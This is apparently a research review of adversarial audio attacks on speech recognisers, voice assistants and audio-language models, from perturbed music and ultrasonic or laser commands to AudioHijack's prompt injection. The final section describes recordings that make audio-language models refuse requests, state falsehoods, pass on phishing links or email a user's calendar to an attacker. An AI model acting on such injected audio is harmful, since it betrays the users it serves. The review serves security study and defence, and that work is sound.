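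In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands for Kaldi in songs without simulating rooms. They first recorded the noise added by their own loudspeaker and microphone, but switched to random noise because a perturbation fitted to those devices might fail on others. As files, their songs worked every time, with signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 18.6 dB. The versions for playing aloud had ratios of only 1.3 and 1.7 dB, meaning the perturbation was almost as strong as the song.

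An iPhone 6S recorded two commands played from 1.5 metres away, and the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed the recordings. The share of words it got right in the two commands was 90% and 96% with a small JBL loudspeaker, 82% and 60% with a laptop, and 72% and 70% with broadcast equipment. These rates don't show how often a whole command was correct. One command was to call a nine-digit number, and a single wrong digit would call someone else.

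The extra loudness was easy to hear. Of the 204 people in the listening study, 65% noticed something abnormal in the versions played aloud, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. But people could notice the noise without suspecting an attack, since 40% blamed the loudspeaker or a radio, only 2.2% thought the noise came from the song itself, and nobody identified a word of the commands.

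Neither test shows whether a recording would work in a room that the attacker has never visited. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested this on Kaldi, using only simulated rooms to make the recordings. Their program switched to a new room after every ten steps of the search, choosing the room's dimensions, its echo time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone at random. They made 20 recordings for each condition, played each five times and counted only exact transcripts as successes.

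With a clear path from loudspeaker to microphone, two of the 20 recordings worked in a 77-square-metre lecture room, one in a 38-square-metre meeting room and one in a 31-square-metre office. When a table blocked the direct path, none worked in the lecture or meeting room. One still worked in the office when the loudspeaker was outside the open door. An attacker who can prepare a batch of recordings needs only one that works, but these success rates are far below the perfect scores at half a metre.

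In a laboratory with adjustable echoes, simulating more of the echo made the recordings more robust but the perturbation louder. When the program simulated only the first 512 samples of each impulse response, five of 20 recordings worked with short echoes and none with the longest. When it simulated 8,192 samples, two worked even with the longest echoes, but the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. Keeping the perturbation near the masking threshold raised the ratio to 5.5 dB. Two recordings still worked with short echoes, but the average word error rate, measured against the target phrase, rose from 33.3% to 69.6%.

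Schönherr and colleagues also conclude that an attacker does better without fitting the recordings to the room, but their results show only that knowing the room brought little benefit. The generic recordings had lower word error rates than those fitted to the laboratory, although across speech, music and birdsong, six of 60 recordings gave the exact target phrase with either method. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites reports of successful attacks at up to 6 metres, even without a clear path.

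Protopopov's study of Wav2Vec 2.0 shows that the problem was still hard in 2026. He optimised each recording over more than 700 simulated rooms at once, each containing a box to represent a sofa. His best recording produced the target phrase in four of ten plays. No plays succeeded without room simulation, and only one did without random shifts in the recording's starting time. The shifts matter because an attacker can't control where the recogniser's frames begin.

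Protopopov expected masking to weaken the attack, but the same attack without masking never produced the exact phrase. This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, whose masked examples always failed in simulated rooms, but they had not optimised those examples for rooms. The gain may also have come from a longer search, since the masked version took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the unmasked version. People still heard the masked perturbation as noise. Stronger masking required so many more steps that he gave up before the perturbation became inaudible.

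### Commercial services with secret models

All these attackers had the recogniser's model, but companies such as Google and Amazon keep theirs secret. An attacker can instead train a substitute model on the service's answers to queries. This had worked well for Papernot and colleagues against image classifiers, where 800 queries were enough. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, had much less success against Google's speech service. They trained a substitute on the answers to about 5,100 queries, and only 25% of the examples made with it fooled the service.

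They then narrowed the substitute's task to imitating the target on ten commands, since an attacker who wants to open a door doesn't need a model that imitates Google on every English sentence. The researchers had synthetic voices read the commands at different speeds and with different amounts of noise, and kept the versions that the target recognised with high confidence. This took about 1,500 queries per service. Services differ in which distorted versions they still recognise, so the versions kept carry information about the particular target.

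A substitute trained this way learns little about speech in general, so Chen and colleagues paired it with a large Kaldi model unrelated to the target. The search alternates between the two, using Kaldi to produce most of the sound of the command and the substitute to adjust it to the target. In one attempt to produce "clear notification", Amazon's service transcribed the result of the Kaldi stage as "I don't". As the substitute adjusted the sound, the transcript became "notification" and then "clear notification". The search also sends candidates to the service to check them, and these queries are in addition to the 1,500.

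The researchers attacked Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Echo, and assumed a loudspeaker between 5 centimetres and 2 metres away. For 98% of the commands, they found at least one recording that worked. They counted a recording as working if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays, so a recording that failed 28 times out of 30 would still count.

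None of the listeners recruited through Mechanical Turk could identify a command after hearing a recording once. But Chen and colleagues warn on their demonstration page, *Devil's Whisper*, that people who know the commands understand them more easily. Abdullah and colleagues gave the same warning.

An attacker can also adjust the recording based on the target's outputs, without using a substitute model. Early attacks of this kind used the recogniser's numerical scores, from which an attacker can tell whether a small change helped even if the transcript stays the same. They needed many queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two that needed about 300,000 each, one of which succeeded less than 40% of the time.

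The same paper introduces Occam, which uses only the final transcript. A transcript gives much less guidance than a score. One way to search with only a transcript is to start from a sound that the service already transcribes as the command, move it gradually towards the original recording, and keep only the changes that leave the transcript unchanged. Occam's files fooled the commercial speech services every time, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 dB, so the original had about 27 times the power of the perturbation.

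The researchers' second attack, NI-Occam, needs no feedback from the target. They played its recordings to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and a product of the Chinese company iFLYTEK. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on average, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.65 dB. Relative to the original sound, its perturbations had about three times the power of Occam's.

Wu and colleagues' KENKU also needs no substitute model. It matches a sound's features to those of the spoken command. Because many recognisers start by computing similar features, the attacker can compute them without the target's model or its answers.

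The weakness of these attacks is that people notice them. *Hearing Without Noticing* reports that only 10.78% of listeners perceived NI-Occam's audio as normal and that 46% could identify KENKU's hidden commands. The paper aims to show that its own method is better, but these figures fit the other evidence on perturbations strong enough to work when played aloud.

### Sound that people hear but ignore

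*Hearing Without Noticing* describes an attack that aims to keep people from paying attention to the perturbation, even though they will hear it. The attack program estimates the masking threshold of many pieces of music and chooses the passage that best covers the command. It then optimises a loss with two terms. One brings the features of the altered music closer to those of the command, and the other penalises sudden peaks, which attract more attention than steady noise.

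They recommend dense electronic music and warn that soft piano makes even small perturbations obvious. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their file versions, where listeners noticed something abnormal least often in soft music (15%) and most often in rock (28%). The two methods shape their perturbations differently, so they may need different carriers.

In 2026 the new method and KENKU both worked every time when played through the air to Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and Doubao, a Chinese assistant. Occam worked 77.78% of the time, or seven ninths, so the test may have covered as few as nine cases. The table compares the attacks that researchers played to commercial assistants.

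| Attack | Assistants | Success through the air | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper (Chen and colleagues) | Google Assistant, Google Home, Cortana, Echo | 98% of commands, if two of up to 30 plays are enough | None identified a command on first hearing |
| NI-Occam | Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Echo, iFLYTEK | 52% on average | 10.78% found the audio normal |
| KENKU (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini, Alexa, Doubao | 100% | 46% could identify the command |
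| *Hearing Without Noticing* | Gemini, Alexa, Doubao | 100% | 55.6% found the audio normal, 10.37% detected speech |

The last row comes from a study with 200 participants. The researchers report an improvement in stealth of over 20 percentage points, but more than four in ten listeners still didn't take the recordings for ordinary music.

A listener's distance from the loudspeaker also affects how noticeable a perturbation is. In *PhantomSound* (2023), 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while they listened to six perturbations at four distances. Most heard the perturbations at close range, but fewer than half found them abnormal, and at 2 metres only 10% did. Eighteen of the volunteers took part at home, where the researchers could not control the playback. Distance helps an attacker most when the loudspeaker is close to the device and further from the owner.

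### Poor transfer and successful attacks

Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-made examples almost never transfer between speech recognisers, and despite their successes, these attackers ran into the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues tested several of their songs on DeepSpeech, it recognised none of the commands. When Chen and colleagues made examples on Kaldi alone, Google's service recognised only fragments such as "phone".

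Part of the explanation is that Devil's Whisper doesn't rely on transfer alone. It trains its substitute model on the target's responses and tests candidates against the service until one works, so it can succeed even if most candidates fail. Occam attacks the target directly and needs no transfer.

That does not explain KENKU, NI-Occam or the method in *Hearing Without Noticing*. KENKU and the 2026 method make the sound's features more like those of the spoken command, which any recogniser has to use in some form. The altered sound probably contains a faint or distorted version of the command. This would explain why nearly half of the listeners could identify KENKU's commands and why Chen and colleagues' recordings become clearer to people who know the text.

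It may also explain why some of the CommanderSong songs that Yuan and colleagues made for Kaldi worked on iFLYTEK's recognisers too, although iFLYTEK's models were secret. These were the loud versions, made for playing aloud. The commands "open the door" and "good night" worked every time, while "airplane mode on" failed completely on the phone app.

If this explanation is right, the results are consistent with each other, since faint patterns tuned to one model's gradients rarely transfer to other models, whereas audible approximations of speech often do. Attackers of commercial assistants would then have two reasons to make the perturbation louder, because it has to survive being played in a room and has to work on a model they can't inspect. No one has tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing how well the same recordings transfer with how easily informed listeners understand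 them.

### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tries to improve transfer without adding noise. The attack uses an encoder E, a network that turns speech x into features describing its sounds, and a vocoder V, a network that turns such features back into audio. It perturbs the features in between:

x_adv = V( E(x) + δ )

The search limits δ to a tenth of the size of the original features and penalises jitter and high-pitched artefacts. The vocoder then produces audio that sounds like speech, whereas an ordinary attack would add noise to the speech. The researchers expected such changes to transfer better because different recognisers depend on similar speech features.

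The recordings were optimised only on Whisper's small model, whose word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same recordings gave error rates of 52.96% on Whisper's large model, 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on Wav2Vec 2.0. Ordinary attacks on the waveform often left HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 close to their normal error rates. Running speech through the encoder and vocoder without the attack gave an error rate of only 6.6% on the small model, so the perturbation caused most of the increase.

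In the listening study of *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, ten volunteers could not tell the altered recording from the original in 86% of pairs, and they got only 5.47% of the words wrong when they transcribed the altered speech. The researchers also played altered versions of 100 sentences by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered sentences. The researchers call this test preliminary because it covered few devices and conditions. They did not test any commercial services.

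This attack comes closest to avoiding the trade-off between working in a room and going unheard, but it only causes errors. An attack on an assistant must force particular words, which the researchers did not try to do.

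## Commands carried by ultrasound and laser light

An attacker can exploit the microphone instead of altering a sound to mislead the recogniser's learned model. Microphones turn some ultrasound, and even some light, into the same electrical signal a voice would produce. The recogniser then correctly transcribes an ordinary spoken command, while people in the room hear nothing. Such an attack usually needs no gradients, substitute model or queries, but it needs suitable equipment and, in most cases, a clear path to the device.

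### How ultrasound becomes speech inside a microphone

A device filters out anything above the range of human hearing, about 20 kHz (20,000 Hz), before it samples the signal. By then, however, the signal has already passed through the microphone's membrane and amplifier. Ideally, these would only multiply the incoming sound s by a constant. In practice, their output is closer to

output = a · s + b · s²

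where b is much smaller than a. The squared term hardly matters for ordinary speech, but strong ultrasound makes it useful to an attacker.

The attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. The loudspeaker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and varies its strength to follow the waveform of the speech. If v(t) is the speech and f the carrier's frequency, the loudspeaker plays

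s(t) = (1 + v(t)) · cos(2πft)

This signal contains only frequencies close to f, so nobody hears it. The square of a cosine equals one half plus half a cosine of twice the frequency, so the squared term becomes

b · s² = (b/2) · (1 + 2v + v²) + components near 2f

The device's filter removes the original ultrasound and the components near 2f. This leaves a silent constant, the speech at strength b, and a weaker distortion, v².

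Suppose the speech is a 1 kHz tone and the carrier is at 30 kHz. The loudspeaker then plays 30 kHz at full strength and 29 and 31 kHz at half strength. Squaring creates new tones at the sums and differences of these frequencies. The filter removes the sums, which lie between 58 and 62 kHz. The differences 31 − 30 and 30 − 29 both give 1 kHz, with a combined strength of b. The difference 31 − 29 gives 2 kHz at a strength of b/4, or about 12 dB weaker. The device records the original tone with a faint overtone, although the air carried nothing below 29 kHz.

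Real speech contains many frequencies, so its distortion is more complicated. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested whether a recogniser could still use the distorted speech. They recorded the word "Hey" played normally and by ultrasound, and compared the Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients of each recording with the original's. The difference was 3.1 for normal playback and 7.6 for ultrasound. Recognisers can usually tolerate differences below 8.

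Squaring also limits the range. If the ultrasound arrives half as strong, the recovered speech is only a quarter as strong, so it fades with distance much faster than a voice does.

### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic commands on 16 device models with seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The devices included phones, laptops, an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The researchers made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in the Audi's navigation system.

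Most tests used laboratory equipment. A phone supplied the speech, a signal generator modulated it, and an ultrasonic loudspeaker played it at 125 dB, measured 10 centimetres away. A command counted as recognised only if every word was right.

The range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. Only an iPhone 4s, the Apple Watch and the Echo responded from more than a metre away, and several phones recognised commands only within 10 centimetres. According to the paper's text, commands worked on all the hardware. However, its table of results shows that the iPhone 6 Plus woke up when the loudspeaker was 2 centimetres away but did not recognise the command that followed.

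Background noise also affected recognition. The Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise.

Zhang and colleagues also built a portable version for an attacker who walks past the victim. Commands from a Samsung phone's own loudspeaker reached the watch from 2 centimetres away. Adding an amplifier, ultrasonic transducer and battery, which together cost less than three dollars, extended the range to 27 centimetres.

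### More power without audible speech

In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal report a somewhat longer range, with success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, say that Song and Mittal's signal became partly audible at that range.

Turning up the power makes the command audible because a loudspeaker's membrane and amplifier, like a microphone, square the signal at high power. Roy and colleagues solved this by splitting the signal between two loudspeakers. One plays only the carrier, cos(2πft), and the other plays v · cos(2πft), where v is the speech. When the first squares its signal, the only low-frequency result is a constant. The second produces v², which is garbled and doesn't contain v. The two waves combine at the microphone, which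 recreates v by squaring their sum.

People can still hear the leaked v² when the power is high. The researchers therefore divided the speech into frequency bands and played each band on separate loudspeakers, so that frequencies from different bands could not mix before they reached the microphone. By their analysis, this weakens each loudspeaker's leak and concentrates it below 50 Hz, where people hear poorly. A program chose the band boundaries to keep the total leak as far as possible below the threshold of hearing. Dividing the speech lowered the leak from almost 5 dB above the threshold to 5–10 dB below it.

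The finished array had 61 small loudspeakers, 30 for the six bands of speech and 31 for the carrier. At 6 watts, it reached an Amazon Echo from 24 feet (7.3 metres) and a Samsung phone from 30 feet (9.1 metres). The attack also worked from outside a house through open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues expect that more power would extend the range, but they don't know whether such strong ultrasound would get through a wall or create audible sound in the listener's ear.

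### Table tops and ordinary loudspeakers

SurfingAttack (2020) sends the ultrasound through a table top to a device lying on it. The attacker needs access to the table but no clear path through the air. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sirens' Whisper* that ultrasonic attacks of this kind typically depend on special hardware.

NUIT (2023) removes that requirement by using near-ultrasound, at the upper edge of human hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. An attacker can then send the command remotely as part of other audio, and the victim's own equipment plays it. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested hiding ultrasonic commands in online videos.

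Zhang and colleagues had ruled out near-ultrasound carriers just below 20 kHz because children can hear them. They also expected these carriers to fail because the device's filter would let part of the signal through and distort the speech. Ordinary loudspeakers and microphones also respond weakly and unevenly above about 17 kHz, so a signal that works on one pair may not work on another.

### Changing a command while the user is speaking

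Users can notice even an inaudible command if their assistant suddenly answers or lights up. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents VRIFLE, an attack that avoids this by running while the user is giving a command and expects a response. It adds an ultrasonic perturbation that mixes with the user's speech inside the microphone, so that the recogniser transcribes the attacker's words.

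An ordinary ultrasonic command fails when it overlaps with speech. When Li and colleagues played such commands over recorded speech, a commercial speech service got up to 96% of the characters wrong on average, depending on the phone that recorded the sound. VRIFLE therefore exploits the recogniser's learned model as well as the microphone. It is a universal perturbation computed with white-box knowledge of DeepSpeech2, an open recogniser.

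Universal perturbations for audible sound have to be quiet, and the one by Neekhara and colleagues only caused transcription errors. VRIFLE can be as strong as the audio format allows because people can't hear it. In a simulation with 29,150 new voice commands, a single perturbation made DeepSpeech2 transcribe 18,946 of them (65%) as "open the door". When the researchers limited the amplitude to a fifth of the maximum, only 649 changed.

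A second perturbation makes the recogniser transcribe nothing. It worked on 27,531 of the same commands (94%). VRIFLE first plays a 1.2-second perturbation that inserts the attacker's command, then plays the second to erase the rest of the user's sentence, including any attempt to correct the mistake.

The perturbation also has to work after travelling through the air. Ultrasound adds noise that can change when the microphone moves by 3 centimetres, and the usual room simulations don't reproduce this. The researchers measured the noise and the microphone's response from many angles and included both in the search for perturbations. Perturbations made this way worked in all 120 laboratory trials, while those made without the measurements worked in none.

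A program starts the ultrasound when it hears the user's voice. At 4 metres, the perturbation reached the phone about 27 milliseconds after the user began speaking, well within the 100-millisecond delay the researchers had allowed for. VRIFLE worked every time at up to 9 metres and 88.7% of the time at 10 metres.

The phones only recorded the sound, and DeepSpeech2 transcribed it afterwards, so these tests did not involve a commercial assistant. The perturbation also depends on the phone's microphone. One computed for a Xiaomi phone worked 94.2% of the time on a Google Pixel 3a XL but only 31.7% on an iPhone 14 Pro.

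### Speech carried by light

Laser light can control devices from much further away than ultrasound. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, aimed a laser at a microphone and varied its brightness to follow the waveform of a spoken command:

brightness(t) = average + k · v(t)

The constant k sets how strongly the brightness varies. The average is necessary because brightness can't be negative. The microphone's output follows the changes in brightness directly, so the attack doesn't need an ultrasonic carrier or squaring. A 1 kHz variation in the light produced a 1 kHz tone without noticeable distortion, and the microphone responded to variations across the whole range of human hearing.

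The small microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane and a chip. Sound bends the membrane, and the chip converts the movement into a voltage. Sugawara and colleagues opened one of these microphones and aimed a narrow laser spot at each part. The chip was more sensitive, and less than 0.1 milliwatts of light on it drove the microphone to its maximum output, probably because light creates a current in the chip's transistors. Opaque epoxy over the chip stopped this response, but the microphone still produced a signal when the laser hit the membrane. The researchers suspect that the light makes the membrane vibrate and that an attack on an intact device uses both effects.

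"Light Commands" used a laser to send four commands, such as "open the garage door", to 17 devices, and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised each command three times in a row. With exact aim from 30 centimetres, the minimum laser power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. The legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States is 5 milliwatts.

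A 5-milliwatt laser controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the available corridor. Phones and tablets were less sensitive, and even a 60-milliwatt laser controlled them only from 5 to 20 metres.

In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home near a fourth-floor window 75 metres away. They needed a telephoto lens to focus the beam, a geared tripod head to aim it, and a telescope to see the microphone openings. Wind made the beam wobble, but the command worked through closed double glazing, whereas closed windows had stopped the ultrasound of Roy and colleagues. Anything opaque between the attacker and the microphone would block the laser.

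| Attack | Carrier | Greatest range reported | Target at that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack (Zhang and colleagues) | Ultrasound | 1.75 m | iPhone 4s |
| Song and Mittal | Ultrasound | 3 m | Android phone |
| Roy and colleagues | Ultrasound from 61 loudspeakers | 9.1 m | Samsung phone |
| VRIFLE (Li and colleagues) | Ultrasound | 10 m, with 88.7% success | Phone recording, transcribed by DeepSpeech2 |
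| Light Commands (Sugawara and colleagues) | 5-milliwatt laser | 110 m | Google Home and Echo Plus |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers used different success criteria and some ran out of corridor or amplifier power.

Li and colleagues chose ultrasound for an attack on someone standing near the device because the laser's spot is visible and has to stay on the microphone opening. An infrared laser avoids the visible spot, and it worked on a Google Home from 30 centimetres. Sugawara and colleagues did not try longer distances because an invisible beam can damage eyes without warning.

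An attacker whose command succeeded could do anything the owner could do by voice. The researchers could unlock a smart lock and open the doors of a Tesla and a Ford linked to the assistant. They could also start the Ford's engine, though it stopped as soon as someone shifted the car out of "Park".

### Stopping the signal at the microphone

The most direct defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a device that resists the attack well. They also propose a circuit that detects modulated ultrasound before the filter removes it, recovers the hidden command and subtracts it from the recording. Roy and colleagues note that adding an ultrasound microphone would be enough to detect the attack. All these defences need new hardware, so they can't protect devices people already own.

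Some manufacturers cover the microphone's chip with opaque resin to protect it from light. The resin blocks the stronger effect, but the uncovered membrane still responded to light in the epoxy experiment.

A device with several microphones could also check that their signals match, which would force an attacker to aim at more than one opening. The devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested evidently had no such check, because they obeyed when the laser lit only one microphone on each.

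Roy and colleagues tried a related check for ultrasound. Air weakens ultrasound faster than it weakens a voice, so its strength should differ more between two microphones a few centimetres apart. The check worked until they sent ultrasound from two opposite sides at once, which evened out the difference.

Checking whether a voice belongs to the device's owner offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried to wake it with 89 others, of which 35 worked. Sugawara and colleagues found that phones checked only the activation phrase against the owner's voice and then accepted a command in any voice. On each of the four phones and tablets they tested, a voice from a single text-to-speech website passed as the owner's.

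### Traces that the squaring leaves behind

Software can look for the distortion term v². It puts energy below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost none. Fans and wind also produce low frequencies, so Roy and colleagues built a detector, LipRead, that combines three measurements:

- the amount of energy below 50 Hz;
- whether this energy rises and falls with the voice's fundamental frequency, the one that determines its pitch;
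- whether the waveform's peaks are larger on the positive side than on the negative side, since v² is never negative.

An attacker who knows this could add noise to hide the link between the low frequencies and the voice, but the noise raises the energy below 50 Hz. The attacker could also play −v² as ordinary low-frequency sound to cancel the distortion, but would need to know exactly how both sounds change on their way to the microphone. This is almost impossible because low frequencies and ultrasound travel differently.

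The researchers tested LipRead on five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones. It caught 98–99% of the attacks, and 97–98% of its alarms were correct. It remained accurate when they added noise designed to hide the traces. They had also tried about 4,000 altered signals while designing the detector. These tests are better evidence than Zhang and colleagues offer for their software detector, which they tested on only 14 recordings, though it classified all of them correctly.

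Roy and colleagues could not prove that every attack leaves these traces. LipRead also works only for signals with the structure of a voice, so it might miss a perturbation like VRIFLE's, which can lack that structure. Li and colleagues report that VRIFLE withstood six kinds of defence.

### Are newer devices still vulnerable?

Newer phones were not consistently better at resisting ultrasonic commands in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 centimetres away and the iPhone 6 Plus did not recognise them at all, but the later iPhone 7 Plus recognised them from 18 centimetres. Resistance seems to have depended on each phone's microphone and amplifier.

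Seven years after DolphinAttack, Li and colleagues played ordinary ultrasonic commands to an iPhone 14 Pro and three other phones from 50 centimetres. They gave the phones' recordings to Microsoft's speech service, which got 10.8% of the characters wrong, compared with 6.9% for normal speech. The phones' microphones therefore still turned ultrasound into usable speech. The researchers bypassed any checks that the phones' own assistants make, so the test doesn't show that those assistants would have obeyed. In 2026, Ling and colleagues reported that near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers can also carry spoken instructions to voice-driven language models.

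The evidence on light is older. Sugawara and colleagues made their findings public in November 2019, after warning the manufacturers, so their tests can't show whether microphones designed since then respond to a laser in the same way.

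## Hidden instructions to models that act on what they hear

A speech recogniser transcribes a command, and a separate program acts on the text. An audio-language model does both jobs. It takes in sound, often with typed text, and answers or acts on what it hears. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of products built on such models.

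### Content or instruction

A language model works on a sequence of tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers. Some models add sound to this sequence by cutting it into short stretches and replacing each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so that the sound becomes tokens too. Others use a small network to convert features of the sound directly into lists of numbers like those that represent words.

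Sound and text end up in one sequence, and the model has to distinguish requests from material to work on. If a user uploads a recording of a meeting and types "summarise this", the recording is content, but if the user speaks to the model, the sound is an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to act on something in the recording as if the user had asked for it. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a forbidden answer.

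Developers can also give a model tools, programs it calls by writing a request in a set format. Chen and colleagues used four: searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. An attacker who wants a recogniser-based assistant to open a door needs a transcript containing that command, whereas an attack on an audio-language model can use any output that calls the right tool with the right details.

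### AudioHijack

In AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Devil's Whisper), the attacker can alter the audio but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The audio could be the soundtrack of a video that a user wants explained, a participant's voice in a meeting that an assistant is following, or a sound file that an agent fetches from the web by itself. The attack is white-box because the attacker needs the model's weights.

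AudioHijack makes the model start its answer with words the attacker chose. Each new token depends on those before it, so a model that has just written that it will email the user's calendar to a certain address tends to do it. In some tests, the chosen words were the tool request itself. The more obvious method is to mix a spoken order into the recording, but the user would hear it, and some of the models don't follow spoken orders.

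The search lowers a loss that measures how unlikely the chosen words are, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Codebooks make this difficult because the model matches each feature of the sound to the nearest entry. If the entries are 1, 2 and 3, features of 1.3 and 1.4 are both matched to 1, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The researchers let the model use the nearest entry when it runs, but compute the gradient as if it had used a weighted mixture of the entries. The share of entry 2 grows as the feature rises, so the gradient gives the search a direction.

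### Why it works whatever the user asks

A perturbation computed for one request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. More of the attention went to the altered sound in successful attacks than in failed ones, where most of it went to the user's request.

They therefore computed each perturbation over 100 different requests and added a second term to the loss:

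max( κ − W, 0 )

W is the average attention from the answer to the recording, and the term adds to the loss only when W is below the minimum, κ.

The researchers compared the variants on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral, using requests that had not been used to compute the perturbations. Perturbations computed for a single request produced the intended behaviour 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Those computed over many requests did so more than 77% of the time. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-request attack but only 1 to 14 to the many-request attack, so most of the benefit came from the variety of requests. The universal perturbations for speech recognisers worked on many recordings, whereas these are made for one recording and work with many different user requests.

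### Perturbations shaped like room echo

To control the model's whole answer whatever the user asks, the attacker needs a fairly strong perturbation, which sounds like electronic noise if it is simply added to the recording. AudioHijack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, disguises the perturbation as echo. It cuts the recording into short stretches and convolves each with its own small set of echoes. The search starts from the impulse response of a real room and adjusts the echoes, with a penalty for making the recording sound different from how it would in that room. Earlier attacks on voice assistants also simulated echoes, but did so to make a separate perturbation work when played in a room.

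AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratios averaged 28.6 to 30.1 dB, depending on whether the recording was speech, music or other sound. An ordinary added perturbation with an ℓ2 penalty reached 22.2 to 27.2 dB. However, the researchers measured AudioHijack against a version of the recording that already had natural echo, so these ratios exclude the difference between that version and the original.

The paper calls the result imperceptible, but its experiments involved no human listeners. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* goes further and calls the sound "completely undetectable to the human ear". The computed measures show only that the altered recording closely resembles one made in an echoing room. "Inaudible" is also misleading because the attack changes sound that the user can hear and uses no ultrasound.

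### What the success rates count

Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) reports success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 open models. Both figures are in the paper, but they do not mean that the attack worked at least 79% of the time on every model.

Chen and colleagues counted how often the chosen words appeared exactly in the answer and how often the model showed the intended behaviour. The press figures are for behaviour. In the largest test, the researchers tried to make a model claim that it couldn't hear the recording, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link or adopt a persona such as a pirate. Three commercial language models judged the answers. Over 13,000 trials, the average success rate for each of these behaviours was between 84% and 94%.

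The attack did much worse on SpeechGPT, succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. The researchers think this is because SpeechGPT has only 1,000 audio tokens, which limits the options for the search. Two other models that use a codebook have more than 16,300.

The 79% and 96% success rates come from a separate test on the three models that can use tools. A trial succeeded only if the model called the tool, wrote the request in valid form and filled in the attacker's details. Averaged across the three models, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on one version of the web search and 79% on the hardest task, listing the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker. On that task, it succeeded 95% of the time against Ultravox, 83% against Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% against Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, which stopped the attack.

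The attack sometimes worked without an exact match. In one of the search tests, Phi-4-Multimodal wrote the chosen words 89% of the time but carried out the search 91% of the time.

The shortest training time the researchers measured was 32 minutes, on two data-centre graphics cards. In that time, they altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip so that Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, would respond that it could not hear the clip. For a ten-minute clip, training took 107 minutes and the success rate fell from 97% to 58%, because the altered part was a smaller share of the audio. Altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised the rate to 89%.

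### The services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial models through the companies' programming interfaces.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
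| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini are hosted counterparts of the open models on which the researchers computed the perturbations, so the attacker knew almost everything except the exact format of the tool requests. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it combines the same audio encoder with a different and much larger language model. Its lower rates show that part of the attack transfers, but exact text such as a web address often does not. The researchers concede that transfer between model families remains poor, and they did not try the attack on ChatGPT or Gemini.

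The rates also somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. For each behaviour, the researchers picked 50 trials that had already succeeded on the open model. Each trial combines a recording with a user's request, and a real attacker can choose the recording but not the request.

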